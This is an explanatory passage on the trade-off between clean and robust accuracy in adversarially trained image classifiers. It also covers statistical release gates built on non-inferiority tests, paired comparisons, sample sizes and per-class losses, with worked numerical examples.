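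Changing the weight $\beta$ in the TRADES loss gives a different trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, and changing the loss function mostly does the same. Wang, Ding and Wang trained the same ViT-B on CIFAR-10 with TRADES and with MART, a method that gives extra weight to images the network misclassifies. TRADES reached 86.2% clean and 41.4% robust accuracy, and MART reached 75.9% and 44.7%. MART's robust accuracy was thus 3.3 points higher, but its clean accuracy was 10.3 points lower. Either might be a reasonable choice, but only the TRADES model has much chance of passing a release test based on clean accuracy.

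A developer can also choose a setting that is worse on both measures. Wu and colleagues varied $\beta$ for a ViT-B that they trained with 50 million generated images:

| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.2 | 71.2 |
| 3 | 94.4 | 71.3 |
| 4 | 94.1 | 71.1 |
| 5 | 93.4 | 71.0 |
| 6 | 93.1 | 70.7 |

Lowering $\beta$ from 6 to 2 raises clean accuracy by 2.1 points without lowering robust accuracy. In the original TRADES experiments, by contrast, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by 6 points. The best value evidently depends on the network and the data, and Wu and colleagues note that earlier work had found 5 best for WideResNets. A smaller $\beta$ is therefore worth trying before anything more elaborate, and each value requires one training run.

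### More data and larger networks

If a shortage of data causes much of the accuracy loss, more training images should improve clean and robust accuracy together, and there is good evidence that they do. Many groups have used the WideResNet-28-10, which makes it convenient for comparison. (WideResNets are convolutional networks, and the two numbers give their depth and width.) In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained one with ordinary PGD training on the CIFAR-10 training set alone and got 87.5% clean and 51.0% robust accuracy. On RobustBench, a 2019 entry that added unlabelled real images has 89.7% and 59.5%, and a 2023 entry that added 20 million generated images has 92.4% and 67.3%. The undefended WideResNet-28-10 on the leaderboard has 94.8% clean accuracy, so the apparent loss falls from 7.3 points to 5.1 and then to 2.3.

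Those three networks also differ in their training methods. Wu and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment, training a ViT-B on different proportions of real and generated images and changing nothing else. The generated images came from a diffusion model, which makes an image by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. Wu and colleagues measured robust accuracy with forty-step PGD, which takes less compute than AutoAttack and gives higher robust accuracy.

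| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2 | 56.9 |
| 10% | 88.9 | 62.6 |
| 50% | 93.3 | 71.3 |
| 90% | 94.4 | 73.8 |
| 100% | 94.4 | 73.6 |

Even a small share of generated images helps a lot, and training on generated images alone works about as well as the best mix. The effect is probably larger here than for most networks, because vision transformers overfit easily on small datasets. A defended WideResNet trained only on the real images does far better than 77%.

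This doesn't quite show that generated images reduce the loss from adversarial training, because they might also improve an undefended ViT-B, perhaps by a lot, and Wu and colleagues did not train one for comparison. If only the defended network gets the generated images, its apparent accuracy loss combines the harm from the defence with the benefit of the images. RobustBench does not count generated images as extra data, so readers have to check each entry's notes to see whether they were used.

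Larger networks help too, though mostly with robust accuracy. RobustBench lists three networks from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) that all used 100 million generated images. From the smallest to the largest, clean accuracy rises from 87.4% to 88.7%, while robust accuracy rises from 58.5% to 66.1%. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), who have the current top entry, combined very large WideResNets with 300 million generated images. Their WideResNet-82-8 reached 93.1% clean and 71.6% robust accuracy, and their larger WideResNet-94-16 reached 93.7% and 73.7%.

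A later method, MeanSparse, added an operation to the larger of these networks to suppress small variations in its internal features. This seemed to raise robust accuracy to 75.3% under AutoAttack, with almost no change in clean accuracy. But a stronger attack reduced robust accuracy to 73.1%, slightly below the original network's. Bunzel's study still treats the MeanSparse network as the most robust because the study ranks models by AutoAttack alone.

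The ViT-L of Wu and colleagues has higher clean and robust accuracy than either, at 95.8% and 75.0%, though the robust figure is from AutoAttack and could also fall under a more tailored attack. Much of the gain came from longer training. Training their ViT-B for 6,000 passes over the data instead of 2,000 raised its clean accuracy from 94.4% to 94.9% and its robust accuracy from 71.3% to 72.5%, a slightly bigger improvement than switching to the ViT-L for 2,000 passes. They trained the final ViT-L for 10,000 passes. On CIFAR-100, the ViT-L reached 82.5% clean and 44.1% robust accuracy, compared with 75.2% and 42.7% for the best WideResNet they cite. More data, larger networks and longer training therefore all improve the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, but they require more computation.

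### Combining an accurate network with a robust one

A developer who has trained both the defended and the undefended network could use both. The simplest way is to average the probabilities that they assign to each class:

$$f(x) = (1-\alpha)\,g(x) + \alpha\,h(x),$$

where $g$ is the undefended network, $h$ is the defended one, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the defended one. Take $\alpha = 0.8$ and an unaltered picture of a cat. The defended network is unsure and wrongly prefers "dog", with 45% against 40% for "cat". The undefended network gives "cat" 95% and "dog" 3%. The average is 51% for "cat" and about 37% for "dog", so the undefended network corrects the mistake.

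Under attack, the undefended network may be completely wrong and give "dog" 100%. The average still favours "cat" as long as the defended network's probability for "cat" exceeds its probability for "dog" by more than

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} = 0.25.$$

So the combination loses robustness only on images that the defended network gets right by a narrow margin. It works well if the defended network tends to have high confidence when it is right, even under attack, and low confidence when it is wrong.

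Two of the best entries on RobustBench refine this idea. Adaptive smoothing adds a third network that does the mixing. MixedNUTS transforms the outputs nonlinearly before combining them and needs no further training. Each row of the following table compares MixedNUTS with a leading single network, which may not be the one MixedNUTS uses. The CIFAR-100 and ImageNet figures come from the list on PyPI.

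| Dataset | Single network: clean / robust (%) | MixedNUTS: clean / robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3 / 70.7 | 95.2 / 69.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.2 / 42.7 | 83.1 / 41.8 |
| ImageNet | 78.9 / 59.6 | 81.5 / 58.5 |

In each case, giving up about one point of robust accuracy gains between 2 and 8 points of clean accuracy. That is a much better rate than the original TRADES experiments achieved by changing $\beta$, so mixing seems to improve the trade-off itself. On CIFAR-100, no single network on the list comes close to 83% clean accuracy. However, RobustBench marks the CIFAR-10 mixtures as using extra real data, which may account for part of their clean accuracy. The developer also has to run two large networks for every input, or three with adaptive smoothing.

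It is also possible to combine the two kinds of training within one network. The obvious method is to add the ordinary loss and the adversarial loss together, but their gradients often conflict, meaning that a change in the weights that lowers one loss raises the other. Some methods therefore remove the conflicting part of a gradient before each update. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, avoid adding the gradients at all. They train two copies of the network, one on clean images and one on attacked images, and maintain a third set of weights $\theta_g$ as a running average:

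$$\theta_g \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_g + 0.001\,\big(\gamma\,\theta_{\text{adv}} + (1-\gamma)\,\theta_{\text{clean}}\big).$$

For the first 75 of 120 passes over the data, the copies train independently. After that, the algorithm regularly resets both copies to the average, which keeps them close enough for averaging to make sense. The developer releases only the averaged network, which is no larger than an ordinary one.

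On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, standard adversarial training reached 84.3% clean and 44.4% robust accuracy. Adding the two losses raised clean accuracy to 87.3% but lowered robust accuracy to 40.1%, so it only moved along the curve. Generalist reached 89.1% and 46.1%. Bunzel gives 93.0% as the clean accuracy of an undefended ResNet-18, which would mean that the loss fell from 8.7 points to 3.9. (This baseline comes from someone else's training run.)

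The improvement in robust accuracy is less impressive because the baseline was weak. The same type of network reached 46.7% with standard adversarial training in the *Robust Alignment* experiments. Averaging the weights over the course of training is also known to help by itself. The 4.8-point gain in clean accuracy is harder to explain in these ways. The gains were much smaller on ImageNet, where a ResNet-50 improved from 64.0% clean and 35.0% robust accuracy to 65.5% and 35.9%, and Wang, Mo and colleagues doubled the number of passes over the data for that experiment. The loss in clean accuracy relative to the undefended ResNet-50 in the first table shrank only from 12.5 points to 11.0.

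### Changing what the network learns from altered images

Other methods keep a single network and the original data but change what the network is trained to do. Levi and Kontorovich (2024) treat the altered images of each class as a separate class. A ten-class problem then has twenty classes, such as "cat" and "altered cat", and either answer counts as "cat" when the network is in use. The network no longer has to fit clean and altered cats into one region, which may allow simpler boundaries. Their method is not on the RobustBench CIFAR-10 list, so it is hard to compare with the networks above.

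Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, question whether networks should respond to altered images in the same way as to clean ones. They measured how much an attack changes the output scores of an adversarially trained ResNet-18. The scores changed less on images where the attack succeeded than on images where it failed, the opposite of what one would expect. The network had already learned to respond very consistently to the images where the attack succeeded, but they were too close to the decision boundary. Wang and Liu argue that pushing for even more consistency keeps the network from using information that could improve the boundary. Their method, RPAT, instead trains the network to change its output in proportion to the alteration, so that half the alteration produces half the change.

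*Robust Alignment* takes this further by looking at images close to the decision boundary. Wang, Ye and colleagues picked out the training images that a network classified correctly but that an attack of only 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual limit, could make it misclassify. Weakening the attack on these images during training hardly affected the final robust accuracy, whereas weakening it on all the other images reduced robust accuracy considerably. With a suitable strength, the weaker attack on the images near the boundary also improved clean accuracy. Their method, RAAT, therefore weakens the attack near the boundary. It also blends two attacked versions of each image and trains the network to give the blend a correspondingly blended output.

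RAAT's gains are small. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy from 82.9% to 83.7% and robust accuracy from 46.7% to 47.9%, averaged over three runs. With the larger WideResNet-28-10, clean accuracy was 87.5% both with and without RAAT. The method probably improves the tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy slightly for small networks, but a model that fails the release test by several points would still fail with it.

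Training only a small share of a network's weights did not reliably preserve clean accuracy in experiments by Wang, Ding and Wang. They found that the 5% of a ViT-B's weights with the largest gradients accounted for 68% of the total gradient during adversarial training. They then trained only about that share of the weights and froze the rest. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was about the same as when training all the weights (41.6% compared with 41.2%), but clean accuracy fell from 85.0% to 82.6%. It fell by almost 5 points for two other transformers. They attribute the drop to the frozen weights, which leave the network too little freedom to fit the clean images. With the TRADES loss, however, the method raised the ViT-B's clean accuracy from 86.2% to 87.0%. Its main benefit is that training needs less memory.

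Papers on these methods often rank them by the average of clean and robust accuracy, which can be misleading for a developer who has to pass a gate. Wang, Ye and colleagues compare twelve methods on CIFAR-10 with the same small network. Four of them show the pattern:

| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAAT, combined with an earlier method | 82.8 | 51.7 | 67.2 |
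| Weight averaging alone | 83.5 | 49.9 | 66.7 |
| RPAT | 82.3 | 50.8 | 66.5 |
| MMA (2020) | 85.5 | 37.2 | 61.4 |

RAAT has the highest average of the twelve methods, but plain weight averaging has higher clean accuracy. Only MMA would pass a gate that required at least 85% clean accuracy, and it has the lowest robust accuracy of the twelve.

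## How does a gate decide whether the loss is acceptable?

The measured loss of clean accuracy depends partly on which inputs happen to be in the test set. A defended model that loses 1.5 points on one set of 1,000 images could easily lose 0.5 or 2.5 points on another. When the measured loss is close to the tolerance, whether the model passes depends on how the gate accounts for this uncertainty.

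### The steps

For an adversarially trained model, the developer can adapt the protocol of Zhang and colleagues by using the undefended baseline as the reference instead of the incumbent. The steps are then:

1. Fix the baseline, the metric, the tolerance and the error rate. The error rate is the highest acceptable probability of releasing a model whose true loss exceeds the tolerance, and 5% is a common choice.
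2. Develop the defended model on separate data, then freeze it.
3. Run the frozen model and the baseline on the same fresh examples, and record which examples each model gets right.
4. Apply a decision rule chosen in advance.
5. Release the model if it passes. If it fails, keep the incumbent and end the attempt.

The order matters because a developer who sets the tolerance after seeing the results can always choose one that the model meets. How large the tolerance should be is a separate question about how much harm is acceptable. Choosing the baseline gives the developer similar freedom, as Bunzel's comparisons showed.

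Release software may also choose the baseline by default. The example pipeline in *The Evaluator TFX Pipeline Component*, part of Google's TensorFlow documentation, uses the most recently approved model as the baseline. On the first run, no model has been approved yet, so the software ignores the limit on change. If a team's first release was a defended model, the software would not limit its accuracy loss relative to a baseline.

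Freezing the model before the test fixes choices such as the value of $\beta$ in TRADES. If a developer tries many candidates on the same test examples, one may pass by luck. *BRIDGE* (2026), which proposes an acceptance gate for updates, treats protecting reused test data as a separate problem from judging a single update.

Keeping the incumbent leaves users no worse off than they are today, but a more accurate model may be available. A gate that uses the undefended baseline as its reference can reject a defended model that is more accurate than the incumbent. A developer who finds this absurd probably wanted the incumbent as the reference.

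### Three decision rules

Let $\hat d$ be the measured loss of clean accuracy, $\tau$ the tolerance, and $s$ the standard error of the measured loss, which is the typical size of its chance error. With a reasonably large test set, the chance error exceeds $1.645\,s$ in a given direction about 5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three rules, which in this notation are:

| Rule | Release the model if | What the developer has to show |
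|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | $\hat d \le \tau$ | The measured loss is within the tolerance |
| No detected harm | $\hat d - 1.645\,s \le \tau$ | The data do not prove a loss beyond the tolerance |
| Non-inferiority | $\hat d + 1.645\,s \le \tau$ | The data rule out a loss beyond the tolerance |

The point-estimate rule does not account for chance. If a model's true loss exceeds the tolerance by much less than the standard error, the model passes almost half the time, however large the test set is.

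The no-detected-harm rule puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, although its use of a significance test makes it look more rigorous. A smaller test set gives a larger standard error, which makes the rule easier to pass. A developer could get almost any model through by testing it on a handful of inputs.

The non-inferiority test requires the developer to show that the new model's accuracy loss is smaller than the tolerance. Uncertainty now counts against release, so the developer has a reason to collect more data. If the true loss is at or beyond the tolerance, the model passes at most about 5% of the time.

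Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model whose true loss is 20 points, where the tolerance is 5 points and the standard error is 10. The no-detected-harm rule releases this model 56% of the time, and the non-inferiority test releases it 0.08% of the time. The point-estimate rule would release it about 7% of the time, so in this example the no-detected-harm rule is much worse than simply comparing the estimated loss with the tolerance.

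Common software tools compare the candidate's metric with the baseline's without adding a margin for chance. A TensorFlow model-validation tool subtracts the baseline's metric from the candidate's and checks the result against a threshold. MLflow has a setting for the smallest change a candidate must achieve relative to the baseline.

A gate's name can also be misleading. *Sports Agent* (2026) describes a data-analysis agent that revises its own components and keeps a simplified version only if it passes a "non-inferiority guard". The guard applies the point-estimate rule, requiring the new score to be no more than $\epsilon$ below the old one. By default, $\epsilon$ equals a threshold for noise in the evaluation. If that threshold reflects chance variation in the scores, the guard amounts to the no-detected-harm rule with a tolerance of zero, and larger losses can pass when the evaluation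 is noisier.

*NeutronGym* (2026), a collection of instrument-design tasks for language-model agents, applies the stricter logic to a different question. A family of tasks is not very useful if an agent can pass more than 20% of them by always giving the same answer, so the gate for each family uses the upper end of a confidence interval for that share instead of the measured share.

The non-inferiority test is well established in drug trials. The EMA, the European Union's medicines regulator, recommends that researchers fix the margin in the trial protocol and then require the whole confidence interval to lie on the acceptable side of that margin. The EMA's usual interval corresponds to an error rate of 2.5%, half the rate in the formulas above.

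### A worked example

Suppose a developer tests an undefended and a defended classifier on the same 10,000 images, with a tolerance of 2 points:

| | Defended model right | Defended model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended model right | 9,100 | 400 |
| Undefended model wrong | 250 | 250 |

The undefended model has a clean accuracy of 95.0% and the defended one 93.5%. The images that both models get right, or both get wrong, cancel out, and the loss is

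$$\hat d = \frac{400-250}{10{,}000} = 1.5 \text{ points}.$$

To find the standard error, give each image a score of $+1$ if only the undefended model is right, $-1$ if only the defended model is right, and 0 otherwise. The mean of these scores is the loss. Their variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, so

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{0.065 - 0.015^2}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.25 \text{ points}.$$

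The one-sided 95% upper bound is $1.5 + 1.645 \times 0.25$, or about 1.9 points. This is below 2, so the defended model passes. At EMA's stricter error rate, the upper bound is 1.999 points, so the model still passes, but a slightly different approximation could change the result.

If the developer had tested only 1,000 images, with the same proportions, the measured loss would still be 1.5 points, but the standard error would be about 0.8 points. The table adds a third case, in which, out of 1,000 images, the undefended model alone gets 48 right and the defended model alone gets 18 right.

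| Images | Measured loss | Lower bound | Upper bound | Point estimate | No detected harm | Non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.9 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 2.8 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 4.3 | Fail | Pass | Fail |

With 1,000 images, a measured loss of 1.5 points fails the non-inferiority test because the true loss could plausibly be as high as 2.8 points. The model may still be acceptable, but the test used too few images to show it. In the last row, the no-detected-harm rule allows the release of a model whose measured loss is a full point over the tolerance.

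A statistically significant loss can still be acceptable. The usual significance test for such paired counts is McNemar's test, which *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains simply. If the two models were equally accurate, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, equally likely to favour either model. 650 coin tosses would almost never split as unevenly as 400 to 250, so the defended model in the first row is almost certainly less accurate than the baseline. It still passes because the gate rejects only losses above 2 points.

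The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has a measured loss of 7.9 points, so it passes a point-estimate gate with an 8-point tolerance. It would fail a non-inferiority test with the same tolerance. The published accuracies are not enough to calculate how often the adversarially trained and standard networks disagreed, but a 7.9-point loss requires disagreement on at least 7.9% of the 10,000 test images. Even at that minimum, the upper bound on the loss is about 8.3 points, which is above the tolerance.

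### How many examples does the gate need?

A good model can fail because of bad luck or too little data. The probability that a model with an acceptable loss passes is the power of the test. Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, give an approximate formula for the number of examples, which in the notation used here is

$$N \approx \frac{(1.645 + z)^2\, V}{(\tau - d)^2}.$$

Here $d$ is the true loss and $V$ is the variance of the scores for single images, which is about 0.065 in the worked example. $z$ is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90%.

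If the true loss is 1.5 points and the tolerance is 2, the developer needs about 16,000 images for a power of 80% and 22,000 for 90%. With 10,000 images, the size of the CIFAR-10 test set, the defended model passes about 63% of the time, and with 1,000 images about 15%. If the true loss were 1.0 point, with the same rate of disagreement, about 5,600 images would be enough for a power of 90%. Doubling the gap between the true loss and the tolerance cuts the number of images needed to a quarter, because the formula uses the square of the gap.

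Hong and colleagues checked the formula in simulations with a margin of one point on the $F_1$ score, a measure that combines two kinds of classification error. The formula gave a sample size of 7,200 observations for 80% power and 10,000 for 90%. At those sizes, the candidate passed 80.2% and 91.4% of the simulated tests, respectively. But they estimated the variance from a very large pilot sample, and a developer with a small one would get a less reliable sample size from the formula.

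### Gates with many slices

A developer may also want to limit the loss on every slice, meaning a defined part of the test data such as one class or one language. Zhang and colleagues simulated such a gate with a tolerance of 2 points and 512 examples per slice. The new model lost 2.2 points on one slice and gained 8 points on each of the others, so releasing it was always a mistake. Over 20,000 trials, the rules made this mistake at the following rates:

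| Rule | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| No detected harm | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Non-inferiority | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The no-detected-harm rule is more likely to miss real harm when there are more slices, because it corrects for multiple testing. With 32 slices there are 32 chances of a false alarm, so the correction requires much stronger evidence of harm in each slice.

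The 99.7% sounds more alarming than it is, because the harmful slice was only 0.2 points beyond the tolerance and larger losses are easier to detect. Still, in this set-up a slice would have to lose about 4.6 points before the no-detected-harm rule blocked the model half the time.

The non-inferiority test needs no correction for the number of slices, because the model has to pass on all of them. If the loss on one slice exceeds the tolerance, the gate can release the model only if the test for that slice wrongly passes it, which has a probability of at most 5%. Requiring the model to pass on the other slices as well can only make release less likely.

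More slices make it harder for a good model to pass. With 512 examples per slice, a model that gained 1 point on every slice passed 96% of the time with one slice, 69% with 8 and 24% with 32. With 2,048 examples per slice, it passed in almost every trial even with 32 slices. A developer who unnecessarily divided the 5% error rate among the 32 slices would never have released the model with 512 examples per slice.

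Zhang and colleagues also tried their gate on small networks that classify handwritten digits, and it rejected the new model in all ten runs. In five of these runs, the candidates averaged about 95.5% accuracy, compared with 94.8% for the incumbent. But the gate treated each digit as a separate slice, with a tolerance of 3 points and only 35 to 37 test images per digit.

The statistical bound made the effect of this shortage much worse. The bound was Hoeffding's inequality, which is valid for any sample size but allows for the largest possible variation in the scores. With 36 images, it adds 41 points to the measured loss. A candidate would have needed to beat the incumbent by 38 points on every digit, which is impossible when the incumbent is already more than 90% accurate. Reducing this addition to 3 points would take about 6,700 images per digit. In the worked example with 10,000 images,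 Hoeffding's inequality would add 2.4 points instead of 0.4, and the defended model would fail.

### Requiring more robustness

A loss of clean accuracy is acceptable only if the defended model is more robust. Hong and colleagues recommend non-inferiority tests for cases like this, where a new model has a practical advantage that accuracy does not measure. In their examples, the advantage is lower cost or a simpler model, which the developer can observe directly, but robustness has to be tested separately.

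Combining the research on gates with the research on adversarial training suggests a rule with two requirements:

$$\hat d + 1.645\,s \le \tau \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat r - 1.645\,s_r > g,$$

where $\hat r$ is the measured gain in robust accuracy, $s_r$ is its standard error, and $g$ is the smallest gain worth having. Clean accuracy must be non-inferior, and robust accuracy must be superior. The model has to meet both requirements, so each test can use the full 5% error rate, for the same reason as with slices.

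Setting $g$ to zero would make the second requirement too easy to meet, at least against an undefended baseline. Ordinary networks get almost nothing right under a strong attack, so even a poor defence improves on that. A developer could instead require a minimum level of robust accuracy, or compare the new model with a current model that already has a defence.

The standard error $s_r$ accounts only for random variation in the choice of test images, not for the possibility that a better attack exists. For instance, the apparent gain from MeanSparse under AutoAttack was statistically significant on 10,000 images but vanished under a stronger attack. A larger test set would not have revealed the problem, because AutoAttack was too weak.

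The gate should therefore use an attack designed to break that particular defence by someone who knows how it works. Automated checks can help find weak attacks. The tool in *Auto-ART* detected gradient masking in 11 of 12 configurations known to have it, although with so few cases the true detection rate could be as low as 64%. The developer must also decide in advance which kinds of alteration count. In tests of ten models, *Auto-ART* found an average gap of 23.5 points when it took the worst case across several kinds of attack limit.

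### Why paired tests need less data

In the worked example, both models classified the same images. If the developer had tested them on two separate sets of 10,000 images and found the same accuracies, 95.0% and 93.5%, the standard error of the loss would have been 0.33 points instead of 0.25. The upper bound would have been 2.04 points, and the defended model would have failed. The developer would need about 16,700 images for each model to match the precision of the paired test.

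Some images are harder than others. If one of two separate sets happens to contain more hard images, the model tested on it looks worse than it is. When both models classify the same images, a hard set lowers both accuracies and hardly affects the difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired comparisons for language models for this reason. In mathematical terms,

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B),$$

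where $A$ and $B$ are 1 when the respective model is right and 0 when it is wrong. The covariance is positive if the models tend to fail on the same inputs. In the worked example, it reduces the variance by 40%.

Pairing helps less when the two sets of results are less correlated. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) compared models' results on original and altered images. Pairing reduced the standard error of the accuracy change by about 40% for digital corruptions, but by less than 10% for the most extreme alterations. If adversarial training changes which images a network misclassifies, pairing will help a gate less than it does for a routine update.

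To use the paired formula, a developer needs the baseline's result on every input. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that two average scores are not enough to recover the differences on individual inputs. The same average loss can come from small changes on most tasks or from a few large reversals. Accuracy figures copied from a leaderboard are therefore a poor basis for a gate, even if both models ran on the same test set.

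Language models add another source of noise because they can answer the same question differently each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the effect of this noise across many pairs of models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with about 50% accuracy typically have to differ by 11 points before an unpaired test finds a significant difference. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and averaging over repeated answers reduces it further to 2 to 4 points.

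Without such averaging, Wang's rule of thumb is that the standard error of the difference in accuracy between two language models is often about the same as the standard error of one model's accuracy. By this rule, many agent tests are too small for a strict gate. For an agent that completes 80% of 500 tasks, the standard error is about 1.8 points, and a non-inferiority test adds 2.9 points to the measured loss. With a tolerance of 2 points, the new agent would have to score about one point better than the baseline to pass.

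### When the standard error is wrong

These calculations assume that the test examples are independent. Ten questions about the same text, or a hundred recordings of the same person, contain less information than the same number of unrelated examples. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading-comprehension test, but increased it by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

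Treating related examples as independent can reverse a test's result. Hong and colleagues tested whether a classifier of smartphone sensor data exceeded a fixed benchmark, using many recordings from each of 25 people. The classifier clearly passed when they treated every recording as independent, but it failed when they treated each person as one unit, because the standard error rose from 0.4 to 2.0 points. A developer can avoid this mistake by calculating the variation between independent units, such as people or texts, instead of between single examples.

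Such mistakes seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If the standard error in the worked example were half its true size, the correct upper bound would be about 2.3 points, and the defended model would fail. The paper also includes a check that compares two samples of answers from the same model. The true difference is zero, so if the evaluation keeps showing differences, its noise estimate is wrong.

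The error rate also holds only if the developer checks the result once. A developer who checks after every batch of examples, and stops as soon as the model passes, gives a bad model many chances to pass by luck. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, recommend sequential tests, which set a stricter threshold at each check so that the overall error rate stays at 5%. In one experiment, they replaced a model only if the new one was at least 2 points better, and stopped early once the data showed this or made it unlikely. On average, they needed 63% of the full test's examples to decide.

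### Labelling only the disagreements

The images in CIFAR-10 already have correct labels, but a company that wants to test a model on its users' inputs usually has to pay people to label them. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) describes DISCERN, a method that reduces this cost by asking for labels only on inputs where the two models being compared give different answers. When they give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so the input does not affect the difference in accuracy.

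DISCERN first runs the old and new models on unlabelled inputs and estimates how often they disagree. The loss of accuracy cannot exceed the rate of disagreement. If the models differ on at most 0.8% of inputs and the tolerance is 1 percentage point, the update is acceptable without any labelling.

If the models disagree more often, DISCERN requests labels for a random sample of the disagreements. If it samples each disagreement with probability one quarter, for example, it counts each labelled one four times, which keeps the estimate of the loss unbiased. It then updates a confidence interval for the loss that stays valid however often the developer checks it. DISCERN passes the update once the whole interval is below the tolerance and raises an alarm once it is entirely above zero.

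Balachandran tested the method on 785 pairs of old and new models, mostly classifiers that had been retrained, compressed or deliberately damaged. With a tolerance of 1 point, 56% of the audits of harmless updates needed no labels. When the models disagreed too often for that, the median audit needed 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when the same statistical method was applied with every input labelled.

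The verdicts were also reliable. In the main experiment, the 95% confidence interval missed the true loss in only one of 4,290 audits. DISCERN detected 98.6% of the updates that lost at least 2 points and raised no false alarms in the 2,406 cases where one was possible. For 70 pairs of fine-tuned language models, the interval missed the true loss about 2% of the time, below the permitted 5%.

None of these updates involved adversarial training, which probably causes more disagreement than a routine update. The network of Mądry and colleagues must disagree with its undefended baseline on at least 7.9% of clean images, because it loses that much accuracy. It therefore cannot receive the label-free certificate at any tolerance below 7.9 points. In the worked example, the models disagree on at least 6.5% of images, so DISCERN would need labels there too. It could still greatly reduce the number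 of labels needed, because in theory that number is roughly proportional to the rate of disagreement.

The method works only if the prediction and the correct answer fully determine the loss. This is true of classification accuracy, but not of measures that also depend on the model's confidence. Balachandran extends part of the method to some of those measures. The guarantee still does not cover open-ended chat, because a judge has to rate each reply and may give identical text different scores.

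DISCERN's guarantee also depends on how inputs are chosen for labeling. If a company labels an input because a user complained about the answer, the sample contains too many errors and the guarantee no longer holds. The standard interval also missed the average loss in 15.9% of audits when Balachandran simulated sudden bursts of different inputs. Restarting the calculation every 2,000 inputs reduced the miss rate to 6.5% per restart period, still slightly above the permitted 5%.

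## What harm can a small average loss hide?

Suppose a test set has ten equally large classes, and a defended model loses 2 points of clean accuracy on it. The model may have lost 2 points on every class, or 20 points on one class and none on the other nine. A release test that checks only the average can't distinguish these cases. The average can also hide new mistakes on inputs the earlier model got right, failures of a larger system that contains the model, and changes in areas that nobody tested.

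### Uneven losses

Adversarial training tends to lower accuracy most on the classes that are already hard. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with and without PGD training. These are their results for the two hardest and the two easiest classes:

| Class | Undefended clean (%) | Defended clean (%) | Loss (points) | Defended robust (%) |
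|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7 | 65.2 | 23.5 | 17.3 |
| Dog | 90.0 | 73.1 | 16.9 | 33.6 |
| Ship | 96.5 | 93.6 | 2.9 | 59.2 |
| Car | 98.2 | 93.9 | 4.3 | 65.7 |

The loss was eight times as large for cats as for ships, and cats also gained the least robustness. (Other passages in the paper put the defended accuracy on cats up to 2 points higher.)

Newer experiments show the same pattern. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that standard adversarial training lowered a ResNet-18's average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 10.5 points, from 94.6% to 84.0%. Accuracy on the worst class fell by 22.4 points, from 86.3% to 63.9%. On CIFAR-100, average accuracy fell by 18.0 points, and accuracy on the worst tenth of the classes fell by 24.5. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) compared 17 defended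 CIFAR-10 models by a guaranteed lower bound on their robustness. "Cat" was the weakest class in 76% of them, and the models with the best overall scores also tended to be the most uneven across classes.

Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, found that ordinary networks are least accurate on much the same classes, whatever their architecture or optimizer. This is probably because some classes look alike, as cats and dogs do. Adversarial training usually widens these differences in accuracy between classes.

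The uneven loss between classes could simply result from a general rise in errors. In Xu and colleagues' figures, the error rate roughly tripled for both cars and cats, but it started at 1.8% for cars and 11.3% for cats, so accuracy fell further for cats. Xu and colleagues therefore looked for an effect that does not depend on such a rise, and found one in a simple model with two classes, one more spread out than the other.

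In a made-up example, a classifier gives each input a score. Scores in the easy class average −3 with a standard deviation of 1, and those in the hard class average +3 with a standard deviation of 2. The threshold with the fewest errors on clean inputs is about −0.78, which misclassifies 1.3% of the easy class and 3.0% of the hard class. If an attacker can shift any score by 2 towards the other class, the classes are effectively centred at −1 and +1, and the threshold with the fewest errors under attack is 0.24, further into the hard class. On clean inputs, the new threshold misclassifies 0.1% of the easy class and 8.4% of the hard class.

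Average clean accuracy has fallen by only 2.1 points, but accuracy on the hard class has fallen by 5.4 points, while accuracy on the easy class has risen by 1.2. Xu and colleagues proved that, in their model, the best robust linear classifier always shifts errors to the more spread-out class, as long as the attack is too weak to make the class centres meet.

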